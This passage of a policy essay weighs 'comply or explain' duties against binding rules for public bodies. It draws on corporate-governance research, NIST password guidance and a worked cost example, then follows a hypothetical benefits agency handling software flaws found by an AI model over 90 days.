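A middle option between optional advice and a binding order is to require institutions to follow the advice or publish their reasons for departing from it. British listed companies have had this duty since the 1990s, under a code on how boards should operate. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud studied 245 of them between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose over time, but companies that didn't comply often gave investors a standard explanation with very little information in it. In related work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies that departed from the code for good reasons performed better than those that complied fully. The good reasons may not have caused the better performance, since well-run companies probably also write better explanations, but the finding is evidence against treating every departure as a failure.

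Officials may explain their decisions better when a particular reader expects an explanation. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, cannot give orders to the Department of Transportation, but the department must answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The UK's Government Digital Service could likewise ask a department that makes its code private to give written reasons by a deadline. Because some reasons would help attackers, the department could publish its decision and the date it expires, and send any sensitive reasons to the National Cyber Security Centre.

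One argument for letting organisations decide for themselves is that a hospital knows which scanner will stop working after an update, and has to face the patients if it does. Expert agencies also make mistakes. NIST's 2003 password guidance encouraged organisations to require regular password changes and odd mixtures of characters, and people responded with small, predictable changes. NIST dropped the advice in 2017, and its main author, Bill Burr, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he regretted much of it. If the guidance had been binding, every organisation would have made the same mistake at once, and none could have tried something else and shown that it worked better.

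On the other hand, a local body does not bear all the consequences of its choice. When one department closes its code, its budget does not show the lost reuse or the precedent that GDS warned about. Local managers may also be protecting themselves from blame. Kimmich and John, guest authors for OpenSSF, read the GDS guidance as barring departments from contradicting settled policy without a credible technical basis. In practice, someone outside the department would have to judge whether that basis is credible.

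The choice depends largely on whether having to explain changes what people do. Suppose 100 hospitals receive advice and ten want to depart from it. Four have good reasons and would each save £50,000, while six are mistaken and would each lose £100,000. If all ten depart from the advice, they lose a total of £400,000 compared with following it. Suppose instead that all ten must write an explanation, at £2,000 each, and that doing so leads five of the mistaken hospitals and one of the others to follow the advice. After the cost of the explanations, the remaining departures bring a net gain of £30,000 compared with a binding rule. If only four of the mistaken hospitals change course, the result is £70,000 worse than under a binding rule.

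Stock explanations were common among British companies, so the second result is quite possible. A binding rule is therefore justified where the evidence is strong and a failure would harm outsiders who had no say, such as when criminals are already using a flaw that has a working patch. The rule still needs an exception for systems that the patch would break. Closing code requires judgement about particular systems, so a duty to explain suits it better, provided that someone competent reads the explanation and can ask for a better one.

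### A benefits agency from the first hour to day 90

A hypothetical benefits agency pays 400,000 people. Its claims website and payment system both use an open-source package called Tallis. At nine o'clock on a Tuesday, an AI company announces that its new model has found 14 serious flaws in Tallis. Patches exist for 11 of them, and the company is withholding details of the other three.

In the first hour, the security lead asks which servers run Tallis and whether they are exposed to the internet. Both systems run it, and both are exposed. A serious flaw with no patch is one of the agency's agreed triggers, so the head of operations takes charge and calls the technical adviser the agency shares with four other agencies. Staff copy the servers' activity logs and change nothing.

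On the same morning, advice is already available because the company briefed the NCSC a week ago. The unpatched flaws are all in the tool claimants use to upload documents, and fixes should arrive in about two weeks. The chief executive wants to shut the website and hide the agency's own code. The head of payments asks how many people would be unable to claim, and the answer is 3,000 a day. The adviser asks how hiding the agency's code would help when the flaws are in Tallis, whose code anyone can read.

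The security lead writes one page explaining that the likely attackers are criminals who want claimants' bank details, and that they would upload a harmful file, take over the website and read its records. The head of operations reads the page and decides on each measure separately.

| Measure | Can the agency undo it? | Decision | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off uploads and take documents by post | Yes, in minutes | Do it today | A tested patch, or day 14 |
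| Cut the payment system off from the internet | Yes, in a day | Do it today | The review on day 90 |
| Shut the whole website | The site, yes, but not the missed rent | Only if the logs show an attack | No order issued |
| Hide the agency's code | Only partly, since volunteers may leave | No | No order issued |
| Replace Tallis | No, not for years | Not during the emergency | Discuss at the review |

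**The afternoon.** Staff receive this order:

> Document uploads are off from 2 p.m. because a flaw in Tallis could let criminals read claims. Staff must keep accepting claims and ask people to post their documents. The head of operations is responsible for this order. It ends when a patch passes our tests, or on day 14 unless she signs new written reasons to extend it.

**Day 2.** The NCSC advises everyone to install the 11 available patches within 24 hours. The agency installs them on the website, but on a test copy of the payment system they corrupt the file banks use to see whom to pay. Ninety thousand people are due their money on Thursday. The head of operations delays the patches on that system until Friday and sends the NCSC a paragraph with the reason and the date. The server is no longer reachable from the internet, so leaving it unpatched for two more days is much less dangerous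 than missing a payment.

On day 14, the last repairs are late and the order is about to lapse. The adviser confirms that there is still no patch and no sign of an attack in the logs, so the head of operations signs a new page extending the order for seven more days. The chief executive has stopped asking about the code, and nobody has found a reason to widen the order.

On day 18, staff turn uploads back on because the patch that arrived the day before has passed its tests. The emergency ends without anyone having to decide whether the AI model is still dangerous. Over 17 days the agency has handled about 2,550 documents by post at £8 each, a total of £20,400.

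On day 90, an auditor from another department reads the two pages of reasons, the order, the paragraph to the NCSC and the logs. Nobody attacked the agency, but the auditor does not count that for or against the decision to switch off uploads, which was reasonable given what people knew that morning. The payment system works well without an internet connection, so the agency keeps it offline permanently. It decides not to replace Tallis, because the developers fixed all 14 flaws in under three weeks.

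The auditor also finds 40 people whose claims lapsed because they could not get to a post office in time. Nobody had thought of them on the first morning. The agency pays them what it owes and adds to its one-page form a question about who will be unable to use the alternative.
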